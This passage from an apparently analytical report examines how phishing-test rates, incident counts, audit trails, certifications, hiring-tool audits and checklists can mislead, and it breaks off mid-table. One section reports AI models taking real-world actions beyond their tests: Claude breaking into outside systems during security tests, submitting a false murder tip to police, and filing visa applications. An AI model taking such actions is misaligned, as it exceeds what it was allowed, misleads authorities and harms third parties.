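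Trained employees' advantage over the control group was more than 9 points larger on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis describe this interaction between training and difficulty as not significant, although its p-value for clicks is 0.014, below the usual 0.05 threshold. Only about 170 people in the control group would have received a hard email, so a few clicks could have produced the pattern. But it deserves another trial, because if it is real, training helps most against the emails that matter most, and an average over mostly easy emails would hide that.

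Rozema and Davis warn that a company can meet a click-rate target, such as 2%, by sending test emails that are easy to spot. The San Diego password email would have met that target even among staff who had never seen a training page.

The Phish Scale may also be becoming outdated, because attackers who write with AI needn't make spelling mistakes. Rozema and Davis ask whether the scale will stay relevant. In *Phish Out of Water*, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested 26 cues of five types on more than 50,000 Walmart employees, of whom 7.22% clicked. Their preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue made no difference, but leave open whether the number of cues matters, as the scale assumes.

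### Are repeat clickers a type of person?

Some employers use test results to pick out individuals. One healthcare employer, for example, required employees to take training after five clicks. Whether this makes sense depends on why the same people keep clicking.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 192,840 phishing-test emails that a large research university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff in 17 rounds from 2016 to 2020. Anyone who clicked saw a training page. Employees who clicked in one round had a 20.0% click rate in the next, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't clicked.

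A gap of that size can appear even if clicking doesn't make people more likely to click again and the training page doesn't backfire. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 employees click on 40% of test emails, the other 900 click on 7%, and these rates never change. In the first round, 40 people from the first group and 63 from the second click. In the second round, about 20 of those 103 click again, or 19.8%. Of the 897 who didn't click the first time, about 83 do so now, or 9.2%. These rates are almost exactly the university's figures.

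The same imaginary firm could make its training look effective by giving a course to the 103 people who clicked. About 80% of them would pass the next test, but they would have passed without the course too.

Hydari and colleagues made two adjustments to separate the effect of a click from lasting differences between people. The first weights the records so that clickers and non-clickers have similar histories of earlier clicks and reports. The second estimates each person's lasting tendency to click, using evidence such as their response to their first test email, and removes it from the comparison.

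| Adjustment | Extra chance of clicking on the next email after a click |
|---|---|
| Neither | 11.6 points |
| Similar histories only | 9.8 points |
| Standing differences only | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Hydari and colleagues treat 1.4 points as the lower limit for the causal effect and 7.1 as a plausible upper limit, because their estimate of each employee's lasting tendency to click is imperfect. They also say that this tendency explains most repeat clicking. That holds near the lower limit, where the causal effect accounts for about an eighth of the 11.6 points. At the upper limit it accounts for about three-fifths, so the share due to employees' tendencies is less certain than their summary suggests.

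An ordinary analysis of the same logs, comparing each employee with his or her own average, gives a misleading fall of 8.8 points after a click. The fall is an artifact of short records, though a company could take it as proof that its training works. With only about ten emails per person, a single click raises that person's average and makes the other emails look better by comparison.

The university's data also can't show whether the extra clicks come from clicking itself or from the training page, because everyone who clicked saw a training page. The San Diego trial could separate the two because some people who clicked saw only an error message.

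The order of the emails also matters. A previous click raised the chance of another by 4.1 percentage points when the next email used none of the same tactics, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by 11.1 points when it used exactly the same ones. A company that repeats one kind of email will therefore find more repeat clickers than one that varies them. The effect of a previous click almost vanished after training pages that combined an emotional or rule-of-thumb message with a prompt to report suspicious emails. But there were only 17 pages, each tied to one email, so this result needs further study.

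San Diego's figures suggest that some employees are more likely to click than others, though the difference is smaller than "repeat clicker" implies. If all employees there had been equally likely to click on each email, about two-thirds would have clicked at least once and fewer than 1% four times or more. In fact, 56% clicked at least once and 3.5% four times or more. Hundreds of people who had passed seven tests in a row clicked on the eighth, so an employer that trained only its worst performers would miss most of those who eventually click.

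### Test clicks and real clicks

Netskope also counts clicks on real phishing links. In an average month, 87 of every 10,000 users (0.87%) click on one, down from 119 a year earlier. The current rate is about a fifteenth of the average rate for a test email in San Diego.

The two rates measure different things. Everyone in a test receives the email, because the IT department sets the filter to let it through, whereas a real phishing email has to get past the filter first. A monthly rate of 0.87% of all users means that 8.7% of recipients clicked if one user in ten received a real phishing email, or 0.87% if every user did. Netskope treats the 27% fall as a decline in users' susceptibility, but better filters or fewer attacks would also lower the rate. Software can also count only clicks on links that it recognizes as phishing.

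The real click rate is still more useful than the test rate for estimating harm. At 87 in 10,000, a company of 1,000 people should expect about nine clicks on real phishing links a month, whatever its test results. Many people who click don't go on to enter a password. In Fortra's tests, 1.99% of recipients did, a little over a third of those who clicked.

Click rates also contain errors unrelated to employees' behavior. Mail systems open links automatically to check them, and a wrong setting let Microsoft's system do this in two early months of the San Diego trial. Ho and colleagues discarded every click that came from Microsoft's network. They also discarded results from the third and fourth months for part of the control group, because the filter had quarantined nearly all of that group's test emails and the results would have made some untrained employees look almost perfect. A company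 that fixes a setting like this between two tests will see its click rate change, and may well attribute the change to its staff.

### Reports and the time to the first one

The reporting rate, the share of recipients who tell the security team about an email, may matter more than the click rate, because one report can protect everyone else. It varies just as much between organizations: 16.81% at Walmart, 9.6% at the financial technology firm and 5.62% at the university. Reporting is also concentrated in a few people. At the university, employees who had reported one test email reported the next 42.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for everyone else. A rising rate could therefore come from a small group of employees, though a small group is enough to provide early warning.

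A report needs to arrive in time to be useful. Rozema and Davis found that the first report came before the first click for 53% of the 17 emails that drew both. Since employees clicked and reported about equally often, that is roughly what chance would produce. The share was 67% without training, 75% after the videos and 29% after the interactive exercises, but with so few emails these differences could easily be chance. When more people receive an email, the first report and the first click both come sooner, so first-report times are comparable only between mailings of similar size.

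Half of all reports arrived within 21 minutes. When the report came first, it typically led by about half an hour, and Rozema and Davis conclude that a company would need automated removal to use that lead.

A better measure might be the number of employees who click before the company removes the email from inboxes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 recipients would eventually click, but employees' reports lead the company to delete the email after 40 have. The reports have prevented 60 clicks. A training benefit the size of San Diego's would have prevented 17.

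### What an AI-use test would have to hold constant

In the study by Tóth and colleagues, one email invited staff to register for "CorporateGPT", and 0.5% of recipients fell for it. That rate measures how many people believed a fake invitation, not how many would paste a customer's file into a chatbot.

A closer copy of the phishing test would give employees an ordinary task involving invented customer records. The records would carry a marker that data-loss prevention software recognizes, and the company would count how many people pasted them into an unapproved tool. This pasting rate could show the same false trends as the click rate.

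Differences in difficulty between test rounds most likely come from how tempting it is to use a chatbot. An employee who has to summarize a 60-page complaint file by five o'clock gains far more from one than an employee who has to answer a two-line email. If the company used the long file in January and the short email in June, the rate would probably fall regardless of what the staff had learned. The records also have to be equally recognizable as customer data in both rounds. Temptation and recognizability could serve as the two dimensions of an AI counterpart to the Phish Scale, but someone would first have to check whether ratings on these dimensions predict what people paste, as Rozema and Davis did for phishing.

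The approved assistant, the number of tasks per person and the consequences staff expect must also stay the same between rounds. UC San Diego Health told its employees that their test results wouldn't affect their jobs. If a company announced penalties between two rounds, it couldn't separate their effect from the effect of its training.

Some of these things will change despite the company's efforts, so it also needs a randomly assigned control group that does the same task in the same month without the training or warning being tested. The software can't monitor phones, so the company would also have to ask a random sample of participants, anonymously, how they actually did the task.

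## Do more incident reports mean more harm or better reporting?

A rise in incident reports can mean more harm or better reporting, and the count alone can't show which. Telling them apart requires knowing the recording rate, the share of real incidents that end up in the organization's records. When US health inspectors first checked that rate in a national sample of hospital patients, they found that incident reporting systems had captured about one in seven harmful events.

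### Why the count can mislead

The number of reports is a product of two things:

recorded incidents = real incidents × recording rate

Suppose a company's staff put customer data into personal chatbot accounts 100 times in a year, and the company records 10% of these incidents, which gives 10 reports. The company then adds a reporting button and promises not to punish anyone who uses it. The next year there are 60 incidents, and it records 40% of them, which gives 24 reports. Reports have risen by 140% while incidents have fallen by 40%. A board that sees only the reports would probably conclude that the controls are failing.

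The company could calculate the change in actual incidents if it knew how much the recording rate had changed, even without knowing the rate in either year. Reports rose 2.4-fold and the recording rate rose fourfold, so incidents fell by 40% (2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.6).

A high recording rate limits how misleading the count can be, because no organization can record more than 100% of its incidents. If the company recorded at least half of its incidents in the first year, its 10 reports mean there were at most 20. The next year's 24 reports mean there were at least 24, so incidents must have risen. If it recorded only 10% in the first year, there were 100 incidents, and the number could have risen or fallen the next year.

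The rise in Danish breach reports and Netskope's doubled violation count are ambiguous for this reason.

### How much hospitals miss

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI incidents in ordinary workplaces gets recorded. Hospitals are the best substitute, because a patient's medical record often contains evidence of harm that no one reported. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has twice compared medical records with incident reports.

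HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) used a random sample of 780 patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people. Reviewers screened their records for signs of harm, such as a diagnosis not present on admission, and physicians then examined 420 cases in detail. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors described each event to the hospital and asked whether its incident reporting system had captured it.

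HHS OIG's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025), examined the same question for patients discharged ten years later. Its detailed figures are cited here from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*.

| | 2012 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 780, discharged October 2008 | 770, discharged October 2018 |
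| Harm events the inspectors identified | 302 | 299 |
| Events the hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 253 (86%) | 49% |
| Unclear | none | 16% |
| Hospital systems that counted | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |

The later capture rate was somewhere between 35% and 51%, depending on how the unclear cases are counted. The increase from 14% doesn't necessarily mean that staff report more than they did in 2008, because the 2025 review also counted other ways of detecting harm, such as the hospitals' own reviews of medical records.

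All 189 hospitals that answered in 2012 had an incident reporting system, so an auditor checking whether the control existed would have passed all of them. Accreditors, who certify most US hospitals, told inspectors that they wouldn't examine how a hospital collects reports unless a problem came up.

Staff were no more likely to report serious harm than other harm. In the 2012 review, they reported only 2 of the 18 events that led to death or permanent disability. Whether an event looked like an incident mattered more. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only 1 of 17 events connected with catheters, such as infections. A hospital could therefore treat a trend in reported falls as a fairly accurate measure of actual falls, but a rise in catheter reports might only mean that one ward had started reporting these events.

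Administrators attributed most of the gap to staff's view of what was reportable. They thought staff hadn't considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because there was no visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually report but hadn't this time. The 34 hospitals whose administrators gave interviews told staff to report any harm, but none had a list of what that included.

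These rates could be wrong in either direction. In the 2012 review, hospitals answered about two years after the events, and some may have lost reports or held them back for fear of lawsuits, so the true capture rate may be higher than 14%. But medical records leave out harm that nobody noticed, which would make the true rate lower.

Hospitals reported even fewer events to regulators. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, federal or state rules required them to report 15 of the 94 captured events, and they reported 5. A count of those mandatory reports would have included 5 of the 266 events.

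Reports also have to lead to a fix to reduce harm. Of the 40 captured events in the 2012 review, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a policy change. In the later review, hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which inspectors had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements.

The reasons hospital staff don't report incidents probably apply to AI too. An employee may mistake an invented figure in a client letter for an ordinary typo, just as nurses treated some infections as routine. Leaks into personal accounts may be even less likely to be reported, because the only witness is often the person who broke the rule. But these are analogies, and the 14% is not an estimate for AI.

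### Estimating the incidents nobody recorded

A company can estimate what share of its incidents it records if it has two separate sources of incident records. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They mark the animals they catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose staff report 40 leaks in a year, the company's logs show 60, and 12 appear in both. The logs caught 12 of the 40 that staff reported, or 30%. If the logs also caught 30% of all leaks, then the 60 they show are 30% of the total, and the total is 200:

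40 × 60 ÷ 12 = 200

The two sources together contain 88 different leaks (40 + 60 − 12), so about 112 are in neither. The recording rate is 20% for staff reports and 30% for logs.

The estimate assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that the logs are as likely to catch a leak that staff reported as one they didn't. This often fails because some leaks are more conspicuous than others. Imagine that the true total is 200, half of them blatant (an entire customer list) and half subtle (one name in a long email):

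| | Real leaks | Staff report | Logs catch | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 100 | 30 | 50 | 15 |
| Subtle | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 60 | 16 |

The two sources are independent within each row, but the totals give an estimate of 40 × 60 ÷ 16 = 150. When the same incidents are easy for both sources to catch, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. Estimating blatant and subtle leaks separately and adding the results would correct this error, if the company can tell the two kinds apart. The estimate omits leaks that neither source can catch, such as when an employee pastes data on a private phone and is afraid to admit it.

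The hospital reviews have a similar problem. In 2025, 54% of the captured events were found through a review of medical records, which is also where an inspector would look for harm. Hospitals and inspectors can both easily find events that leave a clear trace in the record, so the capture rate for all harm is probably lower than the review's figure.

The estimate can also be too high. If employees who see a DLP warning assume that the software has already alerted the security team, they may not report the incident themselves. Leaks in the logs would then be less likely to appear in staff reports, and the smaller overlap would inflate the estimate.

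Clerical mistakes also change the estimate. If the company missed 4 of the 12 matches, for instance because the staff reports were anonymous, the estimate would rise to 300. If 15 of the 60 log entries were false alarms, it would fall to 150. Even with perfect records, an overlap of only 12 gives a wide 95% interval, about 120 to 265 by a standard formula. That is too imprecise to detect a modest improvement from one year to the next, but it does show that 40 reports are far short of the total.

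### What makes people report

People report more when doing so is safe. US aviation has a confidential reporting system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report to the system within ten days. In the 1990s, the organizational researcher Amy Edmondson expected better-led hospital nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but found that they had higher error counts. Her explanation was that their nurses felt able to discuss mistakes. She studied only a few teams, so the pattern is only suggestive, but it is what we would expect if good leadership raises the share of errors that get recorded more than it reduces the errors themselves.

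Reporting also has to be easy, and staff have to know what to report. Administrators in the 2012 hospital review suspected that some events went unreported because staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report, and HHS OIG recommended a list of reportable events. A list for AI incidents might include "a client received an AI-written figure that nobody could trace" and "customer data went into a personal account", and staff could report either one with the same button.

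Feedback gives people a reason to report again, since someone who never hears back may assume that nobody read the report. The company in the first ETH trial answered employees' reports of suspicious emails, and reporting didn't decline over 15 months, though that doesn't prove the answers were the reason.

Paying managers for low incident counts gives them a reason to discourage reporting. Suppose a department has 40 incidents a year, staff report half of them, and the manager earns a bonus if the count falls from 20 to 10. She could halve the number of incidents while staff keep reporting half, but that might take a better tool and months of work. Or she could show annoyance whenever somebody files a report, until staff report only a quarter. Either way the count is 10 and she gets the bonus. If reporting falls, harm may increase, because the company learns less about which weaknesses to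 fix.

A company that wants a target could use the share of logged incidents that staff also reported, which is 12 out of 60 in the earlier example. A manager can't improve that number by discouraging reports, though she could still improve it by logging fewer incidents.

### What AI incident records capture

Evidence of an incident can sit in a company's logs for months before anyone recognizes it, so the number of incidents found depends on how thoroughly the company searches. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, describes cases in which the company's AI model, Claude, broke into real outside systems during security tests because of a faulty setup. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts of the model's actions found three incidents, but it missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth, from January.

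Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This result is reassuring because the count did not rise further when the search grew more than 3,000-fold. But finding all four known cases is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%, and incidents that both searches tend to overlook would still be missing.

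Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, treated the scale of the investigations by OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers as a sign of control problems. That may be right, but a company that had never searched its logs would count no incidents, however many had occurred.

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw largely on news coverage, so they record lawsuits and scandals far better than unpublicized incidents, like a clerk pasting a customer file into a chatbot. Their counts also rise when journalists take more interest in AI.

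The law adds a further set of records. The main duties in Europe and California differ in who must report and what counts:

| Duty | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 33 | Organizations responsible for the data | Personal data breaches, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware | 2018 |
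| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days after becoming aware, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | In practice December 2027 at the earliest, when the postponed high-risk rules begin |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
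| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | 15 days after discovery, 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 |

When an ordinary employer's staff leak data into a chatbot, only the GDPR duty is likely to matter. The AI laws mostly concern developers and severe harm, so records kept under them will contain few of the everyday leaks and errors that workplace controls are meant to prevent.

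In October 2026 the White House announced a broader reporting duty. Officials said AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement did not define an incident or name a penalty. If companies comply, the number of published incidents will rise even if models behave no worse, so counts from before and after the announcement won't be comparable.

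### Measuring how long incidents stay hidden

The incidents behind that announcement included a false murder tip. On 18 July 2026, in an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website about an unsolved killing, writing that it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

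Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). It told the police nine days later, on 7 October, and said it had done so once its technical review was complete. The police called the overall delay "unacceptable".

From the first night, Anthropic had the test transcript and the police had the submission, but no one at either organization recognized the tip for 72 days, partly because Anthropic began its review with cybersecurity tests and reached lower-risk ones later. The test's rules may also have contributed. They barred Claude from submitting anything "destructive", but Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying they "did not rule out form submissions". A reviewer looking only for broken rules could have passed over the tip, much as hospital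 staff passed over harm that didn't look like an error.

At least one other submission took longer to come to light. Curi and colleagues report that an Anthropic model submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 in August, and that the company contacted the department on 8 October. That was at least 130 days after the May application and at most 68 days after the others. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of such cases as minimal.

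Organizations should therefore track how long it takes to discover each incident and how long it then takes to tell the people affected, as well as the number of incidents. Legal deadlines cover only the second delay because they run from when the organization becomes aware, so an organization that never searches its logs can't miss one. Nine days would fit within a 15-day limit, although the tip would probably not have counted as an incident under either AI law.

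Average detection delays are also biased, because they include only incidents that somebody found. If a company calculates the average at the end of December for incidents that occurred that month, no delay can exceed 31 days, however slow its detection is. Searching old logs, by contrast, lengthens the average by turning up incidents from months ago, so a company that searches more thoroughly appears slower to detect incidents.

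A company can measure its detection rate by planting incidents, because it knows how many it planted and when. For example, a security team could insert 50 fake leaks, made with invented customer records, into the logs at random times over a year without telling the people who review them. If the reviewers found 20 of the leaks within 30 days of their being planted, the 30-day detection rate would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 54%. The company could then compare that rate between years.

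The fake leaks would have to be as hard to detect as real ones, or the result would be as misleading as a click rate from an easy phishing test. Anthropic has built software to detect and block the behaviors it disclosed, and reports that the software blocked every case in the October disclosure. But its staff had already found those cases, so fake leaks would better test whether the software catches the kind they had missed. Fake leaks would still test only the logs and the people who read them. They wouldn't measure whether employees admit real mistakes, which depends on what employees expect to happen to them.

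## What do audit trails and human sign-offs prove?

An audit trail can prove that a particular account approved a document at a given time, but not that the account's owner read it or that a careful reading would have exposed any errors in it. Certificates have a similar weakness because auditors rely heavily on these records. To find out how many errors reviewers catch, an organization has to give them documents containing a known number of errors.

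### What an audit trail contains

A complete audit trail of an employee's use of an AI assistant would record who used which system and when, what they typed, what came out, and who approved the result. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes also recording the decisions behind the system itself. This trail includes which model version was running, with which instructions and settings, who authorized its release, and any waivers (permissions to skip a normal safeguard), with the reason for each.

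One of their examples is a bank whose chatbot steers a customer toward an unsuitable mortgage. The complaint surfaces months later, by which time the bank may have changed the chatbot several times. An audit trail lets investigators look up the version, settings and approvals in force on the day of the conversation, instead of reconstructing them from configuration files and old emails. They still have to work out why the customer got bad advice, because the trail records the order of events and not their causes.

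The trail also makes later tampering visible. The software computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits an old entry, the stored hashes for that entry and all later ones no longer match the recomputed values. A person who controls the whole file could edit an entry and replace the stored hashes with recomputed ones, so stronger versions add digital signatures or deposit the hashes with an outside party.

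But an untampered record can still be incomplete or wrong. An audit trail misses AI use on private phones, so a summary produced there would appear in it as human work. Ojewale and colleagues recommend that logs favor redacted summaries over raw text. This protects the privacy of staff and customers but may leave an auditor unable to see whether a prompt contained customer data.

Of the entries in an audit trail, an approval proves the least. Time stamps can help show that a reviewer didn't read a document, but not that she did. A 60-page contract takes well over an hour to read, so a lawyer who approves it 40 seconds after first opening it almost certainly hasn't read it. If she approves it two hours later, she may have read every clause or spent the time on something else.

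Staff might take more care because they know an audit trail exists. Ojewale and colleagues suggest field experiments to test this, but their work shows only that developers can build an audit trail with little effort.

### Design and operation

Auditors judge a control's design separately from its operation. For example, a company might require a lawyer to approve every AI-drafted contract before the client sees it. To judge the design, the auditor asks whether the rule would prevent the harm it targets if everyone followed it. A rule that lets a lawyer approve her own drafts might fail that test. To judge the operation, the auditor samples contracts from a period, such as six months, and looks for an approval of each one.

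Buyers of AI services often see this distinction in SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess how a supplier protects its customers' data. A Type 1 report covers the design of the supplier's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated over a period of months.

A test of operation can find no lapses even when there are many. Suppose the auditor checks 25 contracts and finds an approval for every one. If 11% of all the firm's contracts lacked approval, a sample of 25 would still include none of them about 5% of the time. A firm with 10,000 contracts could therefore pass this test with roughly 1,100 approvals missing.

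The sample also tests only whether the approvals exist. To check whether the lawyer's review was effective, an auditor can repeat it, reading the contract and looking for errors she missed. This method, called reperformance, gives much better evidence, but it takes an hour or more per contract, while checking for an approval takes a minute.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tests

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to govern its AI. To be certified, an organization must assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people. It must also consider an annex of 38 controls and justify any it leaves out, then audit itself and report the results to its senior managers.

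An outside certification body first examines the documents and then checks whether the organization follows them. It does smaller audits in the next two years and repeats the full audit in the third. The certificate therefore covers how controls are designed and, to some extent, how they operate, which makes it stronger evidence than a policy on a website.

The auditors examine the management system, not the AI's output. The standard sets no maximum error rate for a chatbot and no minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch. A company can choose its own targets, and could meet them all while its reviewers miss most of the figures the AI invented. A certificate also covers only the part of the organization named in its scope, so a supplier might hold one for the team that builds its assistant but not for its customer-service department.

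The standard is too new to have a long record of results, so the best evidence comes from older certificates of the same kind. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies, comparing those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar ones that hadn't. Adopters were more likely to survive, and their sales and employment grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs didn't fall.

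Matching similar companies removes only the differences that researchers can observe, and companies that volunteer for an audit may already have better managers. ISO 9001 also isn't mainly about safety, so a weak effect on injuries isn't very surprising. For AI, this suggests that certified companies may well do better than others, but a buyer can't assume they do better on the particular harm the buyer is worried about.

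### New York's audits of hiring algorithms

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has allowed employers in the city to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that they use the tool.

These audits mainly report the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If a tool advances 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment law conventionally treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum.

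For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two companies can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each company decides for itself whether the law covers its use. The data are not enough to conclude that about 95% of the employers broke the law.

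An employer without a visible audit or notice may have no such tool, may have judged that its tool falls outside the law, or may be unaware of the law. It may also be looking for an auditor, notifying candidates by email, or hiding an audit it didn't like, or it may have posted the documents where the students didn't find them. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty null compliance, because an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers had tools within the law's scope, but only 9% if 200 did.

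Employers' own accounts are inconclusive. Of the 26 that replied to the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said that, to comply, it had stopped using its tools for New York jobs. That is a real change in behavior, but a search for audits would miss it.

The published audits also probably make the tools look better than they are. Of the 386 impact ratios in them, only 9 were below 0.8. But auditors told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. If half of 100 tools had ratios below 0.8, and 20 employers with good results published their audits but only one with bad results did, then 20 of the 21 published audits (95%) would look fine.

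An employer has a reason to hold back a bad result, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year and a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. One employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 in two categories before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) also analyzed audits produced under the law, but no analysis of public documents can correct for the audits that employers keep private.

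A good audit result doesn't rule out discrimination either. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports on a Stanford study which found that hiring tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role. Averaging across jobs is one way this could happen. Imagine that 100 people from each of two groups apply for each of two jobs:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
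|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |
| Driver | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Both jobs together | 40% | 40% | 1.0 |

The combined ratio is perfect, although the tool disadvantages group B among clerks and group A among drivers. The city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. Two audits with the same ratio may therefore have used very different evidence and methods.

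### Auditing the enforcer

The city's enforcement had the same weakness as the employers' paperwork. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit of that enforcement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had a formal workbook for these reviews but hadn't used it, so the control existed only on paper.

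The department otherwise waited for complaints, and Wright and colleagues knew of none when they published. The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department. Job seekers could also rarely tell whether an employer used a tool, so the absence of complaints was no evidence of compliance.

That may be changing. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, more staff, a new analytics division and a focus on algorithmic decisions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees, which comes closer to measuring harm than counting notices does.

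The city's record of its own AI use has a similar gap. According to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026), the city relies on agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson responded that the latest annual report listed a record number of algorithmic tools. As with incident reports, the count alone can't show whether agencies used more tools or reported more of the tools they used.

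### Ontario's surgical checklists

Surgery offers a large test of whether recorded compliance reduces harm. The World Health Organization's checklist has 19 items for the operating team to go through aloud, such as confirming the patient's identity. *Surgical checklists* reports that an early evaluation found 47% fewer deaths and 36% fewer complications with the checklist. Ontario, Canada, then required hospitals to report their checklist use publicly, and they reported nearly perfect compliance.

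Urbach and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each adopted a checklist and the three months after. The comparison covered 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after, as *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* notes. The rates below are adjusted for differences between the patients:

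| Outcome | Before | After | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital or within 30 days | 0.71% | 0.65% | 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Surgical complications | 3.86% | 3.82% | 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) |

Neither change is statistically significant. The interval for deaths rules out a reduction close to 47%, but not a smaller, useful one. The drop of 0.06 points, if real, would mean about 64 fewer deaths among the patients in the second period. There was also no comparison group of hospitals without a checklist, so some other change in those months could have hidden a benefit or made one appear when there was none.

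*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, reports mixed results elsewhere. In one US study of 6,935 patients, infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but deaths and the overall infection rate hardly changed. That study tested nine outcomes, so even if the checklist had no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 37%, assuming the outcomes were independent.

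The main reply to the Ontario study is that the hospitals ticked off the checks without doing them. Observers have seen this happen elsewhere. Russ and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Variation in Use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in the Operating Room*, watched teams in English hospitals go through the checks before the first incision. Team members were absent in more than 40% of cases, and teams failed to pause or focus in more than 70%.

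Ontario had a policy-practice gap if its teams recorded checks they had not performed properly, and a means-ends gap if they performed the checks properly. Compliance figures near 100% would look the same in either case, so telling the two apart required observers in the operating room.

### What a 98% approval rate means

Human review of AI output produces a similar figure. Suppose reviewers at a company check 1,000 AI-drafted letters in a year and approve 980. That could happen in very different ways:

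| Situation | Letters with errors | Reason for the 20 returns | Errors among the 980 approved letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent AI, careful reviewers | 20 | Errors in all 20 | 0 |
| Poor AI, weak reviewers | 200 | Errors in all 20 | 180 |
| Poor AI, nobody reads the letters | 200 | A missing attachment | About 196 |

A falling approval rate is just as ambiguous, since either a worse AI or more careful reviewers would cause it. The company needs to know the reviewers' catch rate, the share of faulty letters they return.

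Experiments suggest that rate will be low when the AI's output sounds confident. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
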